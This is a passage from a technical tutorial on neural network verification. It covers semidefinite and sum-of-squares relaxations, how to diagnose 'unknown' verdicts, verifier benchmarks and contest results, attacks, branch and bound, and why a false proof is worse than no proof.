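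Branch and bound can always finish this way on a ReLU network. Once it has fixed the state of every unstable neuron in a piece, a linear program finds the exact minimum over that piece. If the property is false, one of these linear programs returns a real counterexample. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic and enough time, and there can be too many pieces to solve in practice.

Splitting the inputs into boxes and using interval bounds also converges, but with a weaker guarantee. Mao, Zhang and Vechev consider the network $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. On a vertical strip where $x_1$ runs from $p$ to $p + w$, interval bounds allow $x_1$ to be $p + w$ and the ReLU to be $1 - p$, so the upper bound on the output is $1 + w$. A hundred equal strips therefore prove that the output is at most 1.01, and a thousand prove 1.001. No finite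 number of boxes proves that the output is at most 1, although that is true. The number of boxes needed depends on the margin between the true maximum and the bound to be proved, which nobody knows until the verification is done.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A number $y$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ exactly when

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y(y - z) = 0.$$

The last condition contains products, so a linear program can't express it. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents a relaxation that can handle these products for any ReLU network.

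The relaxation can be understood as replacing a single run of the network with a mix of scenarios, each of which assigns a value to every input and neuron. The verifier keeps only the average of each value and the average of each product of two values, and arranges them in a matrix. A symmetric matrix with a 1 in the corner comes from some mix of scenarios exactly when it is positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the values has a negative average square. The ReLU conditions have to hold only on average. Minimising the average output is then a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time. A real run is a mix with only one scenario, so the minimum is a valid lower bound on the network's output.

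The matrix links neurons in all layers, so the theorem about relaxations that span part of the network doesn't apply to it. But an SDP can still be loose. Take the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, which always returns 0, and write $c$ and $d$ for the outputs of its two ReLUs. Triangles give a lower bound of −0.5. The SDP also allows −0.5, through an equal mix of these two scenarios:

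| | $x$ | $c$ | $d$ | $c - d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Scenario B | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Scenario A is impossible because $c$ should be at least $x$. In the mix, $c$ and $x$ both average 0, so the relaxation accepts it.

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied when such errors disappear. For the problem of finding the smallest input change that brings the output close to a chosen target, the SDP is exact for one hidden layer under certain conditions and usually loose for several. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) builds some of the SDP's tightness into fast linear bounds. In the case it analyses, a ball of inputs around zero, the improvement over ordinary bound propagation is at most a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the input dimension.

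### An exact convex problem

Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) show how to make the relaxation exact in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*. For each neuron, they track $y$ and $y - z$, which are never negative in a real run. They require the matrix to be completely positive, meaning that it comes from a mix of scenarios in which these quantities are all non-negative. Because $y(y - z)$ is then never negative and its average is zero, it must be zero in every scenario. Extra constraints set the average squared error of each linear equation to zero, so those equations also hold in every scenario. Each scenario is therefore a real run, so the average output can't be lower than the true minimum.

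Brown and colleagues' formulation shows that a convex problem can give the exact answer, although the name Mao, Zhang and Vechev give their own result, a "universal convex barrier", could suggest otherwise. But checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, and the formulation is as hard to solve as the original problem.

The doubly non-negative relaxation, a version that takes less computation, keeps the SDP and requires every entry of the matrix to be non-negative. One entry is the average of $d(c - x)$, which is −0.5 in the mix above, so the condition excludes that mix. It also forces $c$ and $d$ to be equal, which makes the bound exact.

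Brown and colleagues tested the relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. It was often exact, while Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP never was. Dropping the non-negativity condition produced relative errors between 243 and about 51,000. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues varied the width and depth of small random networks and found the relaxation exact in all but two cases, but they leave open whether this holds for larger, trained networks.

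Network size is a serious obstacle. In one paper's scaling test, a standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The paper's low-rank method scales better, but it can stop at a local optimum, so its result isn't a valid bound until a separate check confirms it. That check currently requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original.

Deep networks can also make the SDP hard to solve numerically. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, tested whether the SDP has a strictly feasible solution, one that isn't on the edge of the positive semidefinite set. Solvers need such solutions to be stable. For networks with 20 neurons per layer, a high-precision solver completed the test in at least 94% of cases with up to eight layers. At ten layers it completed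 18% of cases on one image dataset and 26% on another, and at sixteen layers it completed none. Their modifications solved 88% of the problems that existing methods couldn't. An SDP verifier can therefore return unknown because its solver failed, even if the relaxation is tight enough to prove the property.

### Sum-of-squares hierarchies

A hierarchy is a sequence of relaxations that get tighter but take more computation to solve. The best-known one for polynomial problems is the sum-of-squares, or Lasserre, hierarchy, which applies here because the ReLU conditions are polynomials. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) uses it to bound how fast a network's output can change.

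Let $v$ stand for all the inputs and neuron values, with constraints $g_i(v) \ge 0$ and $e_j(v) = 0$. To prove that the margin $f$ is at least $\gamma$, the verifier looks for polynomials that satisfy

$$f - \gamma = \sigma_0 + \sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i + \sum_j \tau_j\, e_j,$$

where each $\sigma$ is a sum of squared polynomials and each $\tau$ can be any polynomial. In a real run, the terms with $\sigma$ are non-negative and the terms with $\tau$ are zero, so $f$ can't be below $\gamma$. Level $\omega$ of the hierarchy allows terms of degree up to $2\omega$, and an SDP finds the best $\gamma$ at each level.

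The network $c - d$ has a short proof of this kind if the verifier adds the two products $c(d-x) \ge 0$ and $d(c-x) \ge 0$ to its constraints. For any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$c - d + \varepsilon = \frac{1}{4\varepsilon}\Big[(c-d+2\varepsilon)^2 + c(d-x) + d(c-x) - c(c-x) - d(d-x)\Big].$$

Multiplying out the right side confirms the identity. In a real run, the square and the first two products are non-negative and the last two terms are zero, so the output is at least $-\varepsilon$. The factor $1/4\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and the formula is undefined at $\varepsilon = 0$, although the output is never below 0. As with the strips, a property is easier to prove when it holds by a wider margin.

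### When the levels reach the true answer

*On the hardness of deciding the finite convergence of Lasserre hierarchies* (Vargas, 2024) gives the standard condition for convergence, the Archimedean condition. It requires a proof, in the same sum-of-squares form, that the variables are bounded, meaning that $N - \sum_i v_i^2$ is non-negative for some number $N$. If a network's input set is bounded, every neuron has a bounded range, so a verifier can guarantee the condition by adding the bound as an explicit constraint. Under this condition, the hierarchy's lower bounds never decrease and converge to the true minimum as the level rises. If the true minimum is above zero, the lower bound must therefore be above zero at some finite level, which proves the property.

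Nie (2012), in *Optimality Conditions and Finite Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy*, proved that the hierarchy reaches the true minimum exactly at a finite level when three further optimality conditions hold at every global minimum, and that almost all polynomial problems satisfy them. One condition requires the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality to be linearly independent. The usual ReLU encoding violates this condition at every point. If $z$ is negative, both $y \ge 0$ and $y(y-z) = 0$ hold with equality and their gradients are parallel. The same happens with $y \ge z$ and $y(y-z) = 0$ if $z$ is positive. Nie's theorem therefore doesn't cover this encoding. The hierarchy may still reach the exact answer at a finite level, and *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that it does so at a low level for many practical problems.

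Vargas proved that deciding whether a hierarchy reaches the exact answer at some finite level is NP-hard, even for quadratic functions on a simple set, so there is no efficient general way to find out beforehand. For linear problems whose variables are all 0 or 1, *Lasserre Lower Bounds and Definability of Semidefinite Programming* (2016) notes that level $n$ is always enough for $n$ variables. But *On the Hardest Problem Formulations for the 0/1 Lasserre Hierarchy* (2015) describes problems that need all $n$ levels.

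Exactness results for networks are much narrower. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) proved in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* that level 2 is exact for certain networks with one hidden layer. In these networks, each unstable neuron may share inputs with at most one other, and each such pair must meet further conditions. The toy network $h$ falls outside this class because all three of its unstable neurons share the same input.

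*Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes flat truncation, a test that examines the solution at one level of the hierarchy and can sometimes show that the bound already equals the true minimum. Sometimes the solver can also extract an input that attains this minimum. If the minimum is negative, that input is a counterexample. A false property produces negative bounds at every level, but without such a test the hierarchy never shows that the property is false.

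### How near a proof might be

No general theorem gives the size of the relaxation gap behind an unknown verdict. For relaxations that span only part of a network's depth, Mao, Zhang and Vechev's result means that no limit on the gap can hold for all networks. *An Overview of Convergence Rates for Sum of Squares Hierarchies* (Laurent and Slot, 2024) surveys theorems about how fast the sum-of-squares bounds approach the true minimum as the degree tends to infinity, but a verifier can usually compute only the first level or two of the hierarchy.

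Getting the same bound from a stronger relaxation is also only weak evidence that the bound is exact or that the property can't be proved. In the two-input example, the triangle relaxation and the full hull of each layer both give a lower bound of 0, but the triangle relaxation proves that $f$ is at least 0.5 once the problem is split into four pieces.

For a true property with a positive margin, a convergent hierarchy guarantees a proof at some level, but reaching that level can take too much computation to be practical. With 100 variables, the main matrix has 101 rows at level 1, 5,151 at level 2 and 176,851 at level 3. If the proof first appears at level 3, a team that can only run level 2 will get an unknown verdict, just as it would if the property were false.

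## Finding out why a verdict is unknown

A verifier can fail to give an answer for reasons other than a loose relaxation. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed 225 problems whose properties are true and ran five verifiers on each. (They have mathematical proofs of the properties, except for 22 networks where they relied on a numerical search.) Of the 1,125 runs, 765 ended in a proof and 166 in a timeout or an unknown verdict. Another 186 ended in an error or involved something the tool did not support, and in the remaining eight the verifier reported a violation that doesn't exist.

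Errors and unsupported operations stopped more runs than timeouts and unknown verdicts did. One of the tools, Marabou, had 57 errors, the same as the number of networks with attention layers or polynomial activations that it could not process. Those failures are not evidence about whether the properties hold.

The checks below distinguish five causes of an unknown verdict. They work best in this order, because a loose bound is hard to interpret if the tool skipped part of the network.

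| Cause | What the log shows | Cheap rerun | What it implies about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported operation or crash | An error message, often within seconds | Shrink the input set to a single point; the failure usually remains | Nothing |
| Time or memory ran out | The run stops at a limit | Raise the limit and see whether the lower bound improves | Little, until someone finds out why the run was slow |
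| Numerical tolerance | A violation or a bound that differs from zero by about a rounding error | Repeat the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic | At a borderline counterexample, the margin is practically zero |
| Loose relaxation | A lower bound far below the lowest margin an attack has found | Tighten the bounds or split a few times; the lower bound rises | Little: the property may be false or hold comfortably |
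| True margin close to zero | A lower bound and an attack margin that are both close to zero | Tighten the bounds and repeat the attack; neither number moves far | The worst case is close to the limit, whether or not the property holds |

The single-point rerun is useful because every neuron is then stable. Even interval bounds are exact apart from rounding, so a working verifier should return a proof or a counterexample almost at once. If it doesn't, the relaxation is not the cause. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) describes a tool for crashes that appear only on the full problem. It automatically reduces the problem to a much simpler one, which makes the fault easier to find.

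### Eight tools on 912 programs

The label a tool gives a failed run is often a poor guide to the cause. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) tested eight software verifiers. These analyse a program's code, including its rounding, whereas neural network verifiers usually analyse an ideal network. The paper's benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property and an expected answer, obtained by construction, exhaustive testing or earlier verification results.

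Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. Adding up the published figures for the eight tools gives 7,296 verdicts:

| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 793 | 11% |
| Wrong | 225 | 3% |
| Timeout | 2,704 | 37% |
| Unknown | 1,361 | 19% |
| Error | 1,154 | 16% |
| Out of memory | 1,059 | 15% |

The last four rows make up 86% of the total. The tool 2LS produced 894 of the 1,361 verdicts labelled "unknown". Its logs show that it stops when it detects functions such as cosine or the exponential. But only 180 of the programs depend on such functions, so either the check also detects them in library code that never runs, or most of these verdicts had another cause.

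Other labels are misleading too. CBMC, for instance, returns an error code when it runs out of time, so some of the 1,154 errors are timeouts. The running time is often more informative than the label. Almost a third of the inconclusive verdicts came within the first seconds, too early for a time limit to have caused them.

The logs can give a more specific cause. One CPAChecker error message includes the name of a standard memory function that the tool doesn't handle by default and the setting that turns on support, so the problem may take a minute to fix. UAutomizer's label is only "unknown", but one of its messages lists an over-approximation of the tanh function at a particular line as the cause, which is a loose relaxation. DIVINE's logs contain no information about the cause, so its users have to rely on reruns.

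Fixing one cause of unknown verdicts can expose another. Manino and colleagues supplied the missing mathematical functions as ordinary C code and reran the tools. With one of the two libraries they tried, CPAChecker's correct verdicts rose from 37 to 46, but its wrong verdicts also rose, from 0 to 17. UAutomizer, which had solved 36 of the 912 programs, returned "unknown" for all of them.

Of the 225 wrong verdicts in the original runs, 215 reported a violation where there was none. CBMC produced 121 of these, mostly, it seems, because it lets many mathematical functions return almost any number. This over-approximation can produce a bad output that the real program can't, and CBMC should then have returned "unknown" instead of reporting a violation. The other ten errors were false proofs, which are worse for a safety case than any number of unknown verdicts. All ten came from PeSCo, which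 reported only 34 proofs in total.

These percentages don't apply to neural network verifiers, which handle much larger networks. On average, the software verifiers solved 42% of the problems about a single layer but only 3% of those about networks trained for control tasks. The results also depend on the tool's version, so a log without a version number is hard to interpret a year later. ESBMC solved 162 programs correctly in its 2024 version, 231 in 2025 (with ten wrong verdicts) and 114 in 2026.

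### Exhausted time and memory

A timeout only partly explains an unknown verdict, because a run can be slow for several reasons. The relaxation may be so loose that the verifier has to split the problem into millions of pieces, the true margin may be tiny, or the network may be too large for the machine.

In branch and bound, the lower bound for the whole input set is the lowest bound among the pieces that are still open. If that bound rose from −6 to −0.5 over an hour and was still rising when the run stopped, more time might well help. If it reached −0.5 after five minutes and stayed there while the number of open pieces grew, another hour probably won't make much difference. Memory can also run out before the verifier has computed any bound. That failure reflects the size of the problem and gives no evidence about whether the property holds.

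### Numerical tolerance

Verifiers round their numbers, and so do the programs that run networks. To allow for this, a tool may treat a constraint as met when it is violated by no more than a small tolerance, which can change the answer. Suppose the true worst margin is 0.00003. A tool with a tolerance of 0.0001 may report an input with that margin as a counterexample, while another tool correctly proves that none exists. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier contests could in principle have counted both answers as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that depends on the tolerance no longer counts against a tool that reports a proof.

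Troxell and colleagues calculated the exact size of input box at which the network first makes a mistake, then tested verifiers on a box 99.9% of that size. The property was true for the smaller box, but several verifiers reported false counterexamples.

Numerical problems often appear as a counterexample that a second program can't reproduce. Repeating the calculation at higher precision can show whether rounding decided the result. The program that will run in the finished system also matters because, as Ladner and colleagues note, the classification of a borderline input can change with the numerical details of execution. If the sign of the margin depends on which program computes it, the network has practically no margin at that input, whatever the verifier concludes.

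A lower bound just below zero is different. Rounding may have pushed it there, but the true margin could still be large.

### Bracketing the true margin

Telling a loose relaxation from a margin close to zero takes two numbers. Write $L$ for the highest lower bound that a verifier has certified and $M$ for the lowest margin that an attack has reached. The true worst margin $f^*$ lies between them:

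$$L \;\le\; f^* \;\le\; M.$$

Apart from rounding, both ends are reliable, because $L$ comes from a sound calculation and $M$ from a real run of the network. When the verdict is unknown, $L$ is zero or negative and $M$ is positive. Here are three invented runs on a network whose margin is about 5 on ordinary inputs:

| Run | Lower bound $L$ | Lowest margin found $M$ | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
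| B | −40 | 3 | 43 |
| C | −0.02 | 3 | 3.02 |

In run A, the attack found an input where the network comes within 0.03 of its limit, and the lower bound shows that the network never exceeds the limit by more than 0.02. The property is still undecided, but the worst case is close to the limit either way. An engineer can weigh this against the allowance built into the limit. If the allowance is generous, a violation of 0.02 may be harmless. Otherwise, even a proof that the property holds would leave very little margin.

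In run B, the worst-case margin could be anywhere from −40, a violation, to 3, a comfortable margin. To find out which bound is loose, the team can try to tighten each one. If a few splits raise $L$ from −40 to −2, the relaxation was loose. If more restarts bring $M$ down from 3 to 0.1, the attack was weak. Often both bounds will move. If neither does, the team still can't conclude that the true margin is near the middle, because attacks can miss counterexamples, as they did on Zhou and colleagues' networks.

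Run C has the same lower bound as run A, −0.02, but its worst margin could be anything up to 3. There are three problems with calling both properties nearly proved on the basis of that lower bound alone.

One is that the property may be false, in which case the lower bound can never rise above zero.

The size of the bound depends on the units of the output. Dividing the output and the threshold by 100 turns a bound of −1.1 into −0.011 without changing whether the property holds. A bound is small only relative to something else, such as the margins on ordinary inputs or the width of the bracket.

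The third is that the last small improvement in the verifier's bounds can take most of the computation. Troxell and colleagues placed input boxes close to a known point where a polynomial network changes its answer. They gave α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound, 300 seconds for each box. It proved all five properties when the gap between the box and that point was 0.005, four when the gap was 0.001, and only one when it was 0.0001.

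The boxes also grew as the gaps shrank, so the smaller gaps may not be the only reason the verifier proved less. But between the last two settings each box grew by only about 5%, while the number of proofs fell from four to one. Five problems per setting is a small sample, but the pattern is expected, because a property that holds by a narrow margin leaves little room for error in the verifier's approximation.

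### Other measurements

Troxell and colleagues propose a "difficulty profile" of five measurements, none of which needs access to the verifier's internals. One is the lowest margin among sampled inputs. Another is the relative gap, which is roughly

$$G = \frac{M - L}{|M|},$$

with $L$ from interval bounds and $M$ from the samples. The other three are the fraction of unstable neurons, the number of different slopes that the margin takes across the input set, and the number of input directions that affect the margin substantially.

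The relative gap makes different networks easier to compare, but it can't replace the bracket. $G$ is 2,001 both when $L$ is −2,000 and $M$ is 1, and when $L$ is −2 and $M$ is 0.001. A report that gives only $G$ would hide that the interval bound is extremely loose in the first case and that the network comes very close to a violation in the second.

The profile can still suggest which rerun to try first. In a benchmark of 90 problems about handwritten digits, the last 16 had relative gaps of at least 200,000, far above the rest, which suggests that their bounds were loose. In a benchmark of image classifiers, seven problems were hard enough that at most two of the five verifiers could prove each one. All seven had margins that depended on more than 1,000 input directions, more than twice the highest value among the digit problems. This suggests that splitting a few inputs wouldn't help much.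 These are associations across benchmark problems, so they can't establish the cause of a particular verdict.

Another easy test is to run a second tool, especially one that works differently. On 14 problems built from pairs of neurons that can't both be inactive, PyRAT proved all 14 in an average of 21 seconds, while Marabou proved only two. But on the 22 polynomial networks, PyRAT proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 16. If one tool returns "unknown" and another quickly finds a proof, the first tool's method caused the unknown verdict.

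### The same function in a harder form

Section 2 described two networks that compute the same tent function, only one of which is easy to verify with interval bounds. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a program that creates such pairs systematically. It rewrites a network that verifiers can handle as an equivalent network that is harder to verify.

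It mainly targets neurons that are always active. In one of their examples, a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where $z = x_1 + x_2 + 1$ lies between 3 and 7. The neuron is therefore stable. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 4.5), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(4.5 - z), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + 4.5).$$

At most one of $a$ and $b$ is above zero at a time, so $a - b$ always equals $z - 4.5$ and $y$ equals $z$, as before. But the inputs of $a$ and $b$ both cross zero, so both neurons are unstable. The example network goes from two unstable neurons to four, and the number of combinations of their states rises from 4 to 16.

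Rewriting the network this way loosens its triangle relaxation. When $z$ is 4.5, $a$ and $b$ are both 0, but their triangles allow each of them to be as high as about 0.94. The relaxation therefore allows $y$ to be anything from 3.56 to 5.44, although its true value is 4.5. Suppose a later layer computes $y - z$, which is always 0. The relaxation gives exactly 0 for the original network, but a lower bound of −0.94 for the rewritten one. The verdict on the property "$y - z$ is at least −0.5" therefore changes from proved to unknown, although the two networks give the same output as each other for every input.

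Li and Nguyen tested this on four standard benchmarks, using only problems that verifiers had solved within one or two minutes. The rewritten networks are larger, so Li and Nguyen also built control networks with the same added neurons but without the extra instability. The table gives their results for 41 problems about handwritten digits. The slowdown is the added running time divided by the original time, so a value of 1 means the run took twice as long.

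| Verifier | Mean slowdown, control | Mean slowdown, rewritten | Median slowdown, rewritten | Timeouts, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 1 |

The controls show that size explains little of the slowdown here. The medians are much lower than the means because many problems stayed trivial while a few became much harder. The largest slowdown for α,β-CROWN in this set was 149. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from section 1, rewriting had almost no effect on α,β-CROWN, and Marabou's mean slowdown was only 1.84.

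The form of a network can also cause failures unrelated to bounds. nnenum crashed on some of the rewritten networks after verifying the originals and the controls. On one set of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN timed out on some controls even though it solved the original and rewritten versions efficiently.

The ReluSplitter results show how little a timeout can reveal about the function a network computes. On the two image-classifier benchmarks, 55 rewritten problems timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Li and Nguyen reran them with a 20-minute limit, and only seven finished. Anyone who saw only those runs would think the other 48 properties were very hard to verify, but each problem had taken less than two minutes to solve in its original form. ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify on purpose, while some training methods aim for the opposite and produce networks with fewer unstable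 neurons. The results therefore don't show how often an ordinary trained network is harder to verify than it needs to be.

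## Trying for a proof or a counterexample, and checking it

Once the team has fixed any crashes and unsupported operations, it can work on the remaining unknown verdicts. A sensible order is to run a stronger attack, tighten the bounds, split the problem with branch and bound, and then try a second verifier that works differently. The early steps are quick and settle many properties, so the slower ones only need to run on the rest.

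The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest, gives an idea of how many problems the steps that need little compute can solve. Ladner and colleagues include results for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which also uses branch and bound, solved 3,164.

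| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Proofs | 544 | 1,982 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. However, each tool found 662 of its counterexamples on a single benchmark of text classifiers, and without that benchmark the 85% falls to 66%. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and solved nothing on several benchmarks. Even so, the winner's extra work mostly added proofs.

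### Stronger attacks

Each PGD step takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The attack in section 1 that used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps therefore needed up to five million steps per property. More restarts help if they reach different points, but they help much less if the gradient points away from the counterexample almost everywhere.

Zhou and colleagues trained their SoundnessBench networks to have this weakness. The training rewarded a wrong answer at the planted input and right answers at the points where PGD had just searched. It kept points from several recent rounds, because training only on the newest ones tended to undo earlier progress. It also limited how wrong the planted answer could be, since attacks found large errors more easily. On the SoundnessBench set in the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, and SuperSimple's PGD found none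 of them.

It therefore makes sense to vary the kind of attack as well as its length. SobolBox, another contest entry, first spreads sample points evenly over the input set without using gradients, then searches around the points with the most extreme outputs. For a classifier, the team can also attack each wrong label separately. An attack that finds no counterexample may still lower $M$, the lowest margin found so far, and so narrow the bracket from section 4.

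### Tighter bounds and splitting

Optimising CROWN's slopes takes several bound calculations instead of one, which is usually feasible. Heavier relaxations are often not worth the extra computation. Wang and colleagues compared a semidefinite method with branch and bound stopped early, and found that branch and bound proved more properties in about a thousandth of the time.

A verifier can split on inputs or on neurons. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 pieces, so splitting on inputs is practical. Doing the same for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs would give $2^{3072}$ pieces, so for such networks verifiers usually split on whether an unstable neuron is active, as in the two-input example in section 3. They choose the next neuron by estimating which split would raise the bound most.

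Fast bounds can ignore the constraints added by splitting on neurons. Suppose $x$ and $y$ lie between −1 and 1, and one piece contains only the inputs for which a neuron with input $x - y$ is active. The verifier has reduced the margin in that piece to the linear bound $0.5 + x - y$. Plain CROWN minimises this bound over the whole box and gets −1.5, at $x = -1$ and $y = 1$. That point is outside the piece, because $x - y$ is negative there.

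β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, corrects this by subtracting a multiple of the neuron's input:

$$0.5 + x - y - \beta\,(x - y), \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

Inside the piece, $x - y$ is never negative, so the subtraction never raises the expression, and the minimum of the new expression over the box is still a valid lower bound for the piece. With $\beta = 1$ the variables cancel and the bound is 0.5, which proves the piece. Gradient ascent finds good values of $\beta$ along with the slopes. Wang and colleagues report that this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than versions that solve a linear program for each piece.

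### What a stopped run leaves behind

Branch and bound can produce something useful even when it runs out of time. For example, adding two copies of the toy network from section 2 gives $H(x_1, x_2) = h(x_1) + h(x_2)$, with both inputs between −2 and 2. The property to prove is that $H$ is at least −0.5. The triangle bound for one copy is −1 on the full range and 0 on either half.

| Step | Pieces still open | Lower bound on $H$ |
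|---|---|---|
| Start | The whole square | −2 |
| Split at $x_1 = 0$ | Both halves | −1 |
| Split the left half at $x_2 = 0$ | The right half | −1 |
| Split the right half at $x_2 = 0$ | None | 0 |

If the run stops after the third row, the verdict is unknown, but the verifier has still proved that $H$ is never below −1 and that the property holds whenever $x_1$ is zero or less. Any counterexample must have a positive $x_1$, so the next attack can search that half and a later verifier run can resume there.

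This only works if the tool saves its open pieces, which is worth checking before a long run. Pieces made by splitting inputs are also easier to use in a safety case than pieces made by splitting on neuron states. A box of inputs can correspond to a range of speeds or distances, whereas "neuron 212 is active and neuron 87 is not" means little to a safety engineer.

### A second verifier

Different verifiers often fail on different problems. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* found that the leading tools complement each other and that none is consistently the best. In the 2022 contest, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN performed similarly on fully connected networks, but each solved many problems that the other didn't.

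The second tool should use a different method from the first. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN use the same library to compute their bounds, so a bug in that library could affect both. PyRAT would be a more independent check because it tracks zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and a list of directions. NeuralSAT adds a technique from logic solvers, recording combinations of neuron states it has already ruled out.

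A different tool can also be useless for the network in question. On a 2026 benchmark about the stability of a drone controller, two tools solved all 80 problems and the third best solved nine. Running a few sample problems first can avoid spending a week on an unsuitable tool.

### Fixing the budget beforehand

A correct proof is valid no matter how many attempts it took, so retrying with new settings would be harmless if verifiers had no bugs. But real verifiers do have bugs, and each new tool, version or setting is another chance for a false proof. Suppose a property is false and each of five setups has an independent 2% chance of reporting a proof anyway. A team that tries up to five setups and accepts the first proof it gets will accept this false property almost 10% of the time.

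The value of a failed attack as evidence depends on how thorough the attack was. A team that hopes a property is true may be tempted to stop attacking when the margins start to look uncomfortably small. It may also be tempted to shrink the input set until a proof succeeds. Shrinking the set can be reasonable, but it changes the property being proved, and the team has to claim the new property in the safety case.

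A written budget and stopping rule limit this work. For example, a rule might give each property a fixed number of attack restarts, an hour of branch and bound, and an hour with a second tool. It could allow three more hours of branch and bound if the lower bound was still rising by a stated amount at the end of the first hour. The rule should also cover disagreements between results, with a counterexample confirmed by replay overriding any number of reported proofs. If the team departs from the rule, it should record why.

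The budget also affects total computing time. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Of these runs, 2,994 timed out, using about 830 hours of computing without reaching a verdict. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% on one network to 14.3% on another, so a pilot run on the actual network is a much better guide to computing time than an average.

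### How much the best tools solve

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. Kaulen and colleagues report that participants proposed the benchmarks, voted on which would count towards the main track, and had to fix their tools' settings before the test problems became public. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The time limits within a benchmark could add up to at most six hours, or an average of 3.6 minutes per problem for a benchmark with 100 problems. The 2026 contest kept most of this design, with 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track.

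| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | SuperSimple, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 100% | 100% | 49.5% |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 100% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Object detection (YOLO) | 72 | 84.7% | 91.7% | 11.1% |
| Images in 200 categories (TinyImageNet) | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| Images in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 64.5% | 80.0% | 16.5% |
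| Vision transformers | 200 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 0% |

Some ACAS Xu checks that once ran out of time now finish in seconds. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. One property, discussed in section 1, was still undecided on four networks when the verifier ran out of time. By 2026, three tools had solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and PyRAT had proved that property on each of the 45 networks in under three seconds, not counting start-up.

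The image benchmarks are harder partly because, for the last three rows of the table, the proposers removed problems that a CROWN-style method could prove. The shares would be higher on an unfiltered set. The test images are a random selection and may differ from year to year, which could easily account for the small changes but probably not for the rise from 129 to 160 solved problems on CIFAR-100.

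### Why a wrong proof is worse than no proof

An unknown verdict leaves a visible gap in a safety case, and somebody has to deal with it. If a false proof hides that gap, the team stops looking for counterexamples and may drop a runtime monitor or an operating limit that the proof seemed to make unnecessary.

A false counterexample does much less damage than a false proof, because anyone can expose it by running the network on it. Agate, an unfinished tool in the 2026 contest, gave 955 wrong answers. Its developer found a last-minute bug in the code that processed its counterexamples. Running the network quickly catches that kind of error, but there is no equally simple test for a false proof.

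The contest's scoring, with 10 points for a correct answer and a loss of 150 for a wrong one, reflects some of this. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is correct, giving it pays on average only when

$$10p - 150(1 - p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when } p > 0.9375.$$

On the 2026 text-classifier benchmark, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, and scored −3,270 points. It would have scored higher by returning "unknown" for all 1,080 problems. A safety case may need a much stricter threshold for answering. If one false proof does as much harm as 1,000 correct proofs do good, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 99.9% likely to be correct.

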